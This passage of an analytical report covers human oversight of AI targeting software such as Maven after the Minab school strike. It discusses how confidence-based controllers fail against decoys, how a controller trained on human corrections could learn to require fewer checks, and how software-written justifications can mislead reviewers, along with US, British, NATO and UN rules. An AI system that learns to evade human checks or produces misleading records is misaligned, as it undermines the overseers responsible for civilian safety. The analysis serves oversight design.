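The weighted average is 0.5. A result below 0.25 means minimum oversight and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate oversight.

An officer makes the final decision at all three levels of oversight. Under maximum oversight, a person verifies the output of every step before the target goes to the next one. Under minimum oversight, the software finds and tracks the target, picks the weapon and checks for danger to civilians and friendly forces. A person sees the target only at the end, to validate it and authorise the fire mission. Moderate oversight works like the minimum, except that a person must step in if the AI's confidence or its risk assessment misses a strict threshold.

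The controller should handle ordinary uncertainty well. Suppose the software marks 1,000 vehicles, 700 of them with high confidence, and is wrong about 5 per cent of those 700 and 30 per cent of the rest. Analysts who check only the other 300 can catch up to 90 of the 125 mistakes with less than a third of the work of checking all 1,000.

Using confidence scores to decide how much checking a target gets fails when the software gives a wrong label a high score. A milk lorry labelled as a fuel lorry with a score of 0.91 would get less checking than a real fuel lorry half hidden under a net. Lowrance and colleagues accept that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, such as hidden tanks in winter when the training images showed exposed targets in summer. But a classifier doesn't reliably give such images low scores. If the enemy brings in good decoys and 20 per cent of the 700 high-confidence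 marks are now wrong, 140 mistakes go through to the final officer. The controller sends the analysts no extra work, because the scores have not changed.

Random checks would help reveal a rise in mistakes. If analysts re-inspected a random 70 of the 700 high-confidence marks, they would normally find three or four mistakes, but about 14 after the decoys arrived. Lowrance and colleagues already want analysts to spot-check raw sensor data for targets the AI missed.

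The knob is flawed in a different way because it combines several kinds of risk. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun may reasonably accept a higher chance of shelling an empty lorry, but not of shelling a school. Lowrance and colleagues expect the setting to stay the same for some time, although one target may be in an open field and the next in a village. Their design allows for more inputs, and they suggest adding the likelihood of civilian harm.

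The controller would also need the age of the evidence as an input to catch an error like the one at Minab. The school entered the process as an old database record, so there may have been no low confidence score to trigger a check. An old, unreviewed record could then stop the process until somebody verified it, which is a stronger measure than the warnings that commanders bypassed. But a commander in a hurry could still raise the risk tolerance, so the rules would have to prevent a high setting from overriding the check on old data.

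Lowrance and colleagues leave testing to future work. They suggest that the controller could learn by trial and error, with a penalty whenever a person corrects one of its decisions. This would be dangerous if inattentive officers accepted almost every decision, because the controller would rarely be penalised and would learn to require fewer checks.

### Logs, dates and second opinions

A log can show which step failed, but only after the strike. Nobody has established publicly whether the databases' warnings about Minab appeared in Maven, and a record of what each officer's screen showed would settle that. One Senate bill would make the Pentagon keep records relating to targeting decisions, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a review of the bills before Congress, finds little guidance on what those records should contain. A good start would be to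 record the evidence on the screen, the date of that evidence, how long the officer spent on it and any recommendations the officer rejected.

Logs can also be misleading if software writes them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, inside Maven, drafted a legal justification for each strike. A fluent justification in every file may show only that a model produced text, even though it looks like evidence of careful thought. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine ones, which would help an investigator see what the officer contributed.

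Displaying the age and source of each fact lets staff catch errors they would otherwise have no reason to suspect. At Minab, however, the problem was partly that commanders went ahead despite such warnings. A designer could make a warning harder to ignore by disabling the "accept" button until the officer has opened the newest image. Officers could still open the image without studying it, but the log would record how long they had viewed it.

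A second check is most useful when the checker has different evidence, or at least has not seen the first answer. For the milk lorry, a second analyst could label the picture before seeing the software's label, which would take less than a minute. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme was a more ambitious version of the same idea. Its designers wanted to embed specialists in targeting teams, according to Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). The specialists would have studied a target's surroundings while the rest of the team read its file. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how many of the programme's staff remained.

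### Rechecking, tempo and training

American reviewers already recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This can reveal that a building's use has changed since its file was written, provided the reviewers look at new evidence. Reviewing 300 targets at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, or a little over six eight-hour shifts. The check happens too early to detect civilian lorries that start queuing at a depot an hour before the strike.

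Limits on the pace of approvals would protect the time these checks need. A headquarters with five reviewers could rule that each target gets ten minutes of one reviewer's time, which caps approvals at 30 an hour. To go faster, it would have to add reviewers. The cap could exempt launchers about to fire and requests from troops under attack.

Commanders would object that surprise is most valuable in the first hours of a war. This is a good reason to strike radars and missile launchers at once, but a much weaker reason to strike fixed offices that quickly. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills it reviewed deals with the pace of operations, and that the US military tends to resist limits on it.

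Training helps staff catch mistakes that a skilled person can see, but it cannot make up for missing information. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would require training in how to question, override or disengage an AI system. Exercises could include planted errors so that staff practise rejecting a recommendation and their superiors practise accepting the delay. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton have also proposed that the Pentagon study how AI affects its users' skills.

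### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software rechecks the intelligence behind a target and can now help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets, and Central Command has strengthened its review of planned targets.

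Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If it flags a school, Central Command can drop the target, but the wrong entry stays in the database until a person changes it. Another headquarters that uses the same database without the new checks could repeat the mistake.

Whether AI can reliably check targets that AI recommended depends on the evidence each program uses. A program that compares a record with a new image and a public map can catch the first program's errors because it has information the first program lacked. Two programs that read the same record, or use the same vision model, will probably make the same mistake.

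Even a good check restores human judgement only where somebody reads the flag, takes it seriously and has the authority to wait.

Automation bias could also cancel some of the benefit. Suppose a target list contains ten civilian buildings and staff used to find four of them. If staff stop looking because Maven now checks the list, the list is safer only if Maven finds at least five. That seems likely for schools that appear on public maps, but less likely for a clinic that nobody has mapped. Central Command could measure Maven's detection rate by adding known errors to a practice list and counting how many Maven flags.

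### American rules

Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for strikes but sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process they may use AI. As of early December 2026, any such limit had to come from policy or new legislation, such as the annual defence authorisation act, in which Congress sets military policy.

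| Rule | Status | Does it cover software that proposes targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force; the president ordered an update in June | Not unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Hegseth's AI memorandum, January 2026 | In force | Yes, but mainly to speed up adoption |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Law | Yes, if enough people use it |
| AI Guardrails Act | Proposed; the Senate's 2027 bill contains its bans | No |
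| Senate's 2027 bill, section 1647 | Under negotiation | Yes, if it uses AI for targeting |
| House's 2027 bill, section 1524 | Under negotiation | Yes |

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it, although the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that the directive does not require manual control. A person may assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

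These reviews might catch an unreliable weapon, but they would not have caught the error at Minab, where the missiles flew to a location that people had approved. In June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

Hegseth's January memorandum, by contrast, contains the phrase "speed wins" and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But one part of it could help prevent another Minab. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that it gives the Pentagon's AI office authority to make units' data available to others. If the office used that authority to connect intelligence tools to the target database, a note like the analyst's from 2019 would have a better chance of reaching a planner.

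The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and explain why. The act also sets up a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, but sets no minimum standard of performance. The team has until June 2027 to write its framework and until January 2028 to assess the major systems, and by then many of today's models will be obsolete. Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a specialised weaponeering tool with 50 users would not, even if many strikes depended on it.

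Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban three uses of AI: launching nuclear weapons, certain surveillance inside the United States, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. The defense secretary could waive the last ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the weapon made no more errors than trained people. The Senate's 2027 bill contains the same bans with no waiver, which makes it stricter, but the waiver would have required a comparison of the weapon's error rate with people's. The published comparisons of Maven with human analysts come from early tests, so a current one would be useful.

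Section 1647 of the Senate's bill goes beyond weapons and covers military AI used in targeting. A commander or operator would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, ensure that it is lawful and understand the circumstances. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers of risk, test them in realistic conditions and record their failures. The House's section 1524 would extend the update of Directive 3000.09 to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. This wording fits planning software best because it includes programs that rank targets or draft fire plans.

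Neither text settles how much time or information an approver needs. Just Security also criticises the proposals for concentrating on the final decision to use force, although AI can introduce errors much earlier, during target development. Even critics of the Pentagon tend to focus on that decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) told the armed services committees that no operator "should be reduced to rubber-stamping a machine’s recommendations". It proposes a legal line around the decision to take a life, but by then the file in front of the approver may already contain errors.

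The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The two chambers have since been negotiating a joint text, which Senator Tim Kaine expects to "get resolved at the same time" as the defence spending bill (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it lapses. Even then, the idea behind section 1647 would probably survive, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal that section draws on, is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

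The Pentagon is pushing for more autonomy. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered preparations for a command for autonomous warfare. The next day, the Army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such weapons would need review under Directive 3000.09, but separate software that gives them a target list might not.

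### The September hearing

According to Oliverio, witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), put decision support systems on the agenda as well as autonomous targeting, which made the hearing more relevant to fire planning than most of the debate.

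The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes the software, so none could say how long officers spend on a target in Maven. The commission has no power to draft legislation, and its influence depends on whether the armed services committees take up what it hears.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

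Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can act as a safeguard. In February 2026, Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and lost a $200 million contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with the company's competitor OpenAI. A legal battle followed, and Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic".

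A company that knows where its model fails has good reason to refuse uses it thinks the model is too unreliable for. The Pentagon could fairly reply that an elected government should decide how its forces fight, and that a commander cannot depend on a tool whose maker might forbid its use during a war. The disagreement would matter less if Congress had already set the limits.

Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would prevent some fully automated strikes but do little about planning errors. It did not apply when Claude ranked targets inside Maven during the Iran campaign, because people approved those strikes. The Pentagon can also change suppliers. Its AI chief stated in a June court filing that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to the Maven work behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

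Another article in Just Security argues that the dispute drew attention to the dangers of autonomous weapons but hardly touched on what military AI should do to protect civilians. It says that software for protecting civilians remains underfunded. One example is a program that searches public maps for schools. Such a program raises none of the objections that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

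The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels", this lets the amount of involvement vary. JSP 936, a British directive from 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, so it covers planning software as well as weapons. It makes senior people responsible for the risks of the AI their organisations use. This responsibility could lead them to catch a tool that nobody had tested properly, but it is less likely to help an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target.

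NATO's 2021 AI strategy also covers more than weapons. Its six principles include traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They have mattered in practice to targeting staffs since NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. A traceable system would let an investigator find the source of a wrong target. But the principles set no error rate or minimum review time, so a headquarters could follow them and still approve targets too quickly.

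States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A group of government experts was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. Its working definition covers systems that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Software that builds a target list for an officer to approve falls outside that definition, even if the officer approves every target.

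A separate 2024 General Assembly resolution covers AI in the military domain, a scope broad enough to include planning software. So far it has led to discussion and reports, but not to rules binding on targeting staffs.
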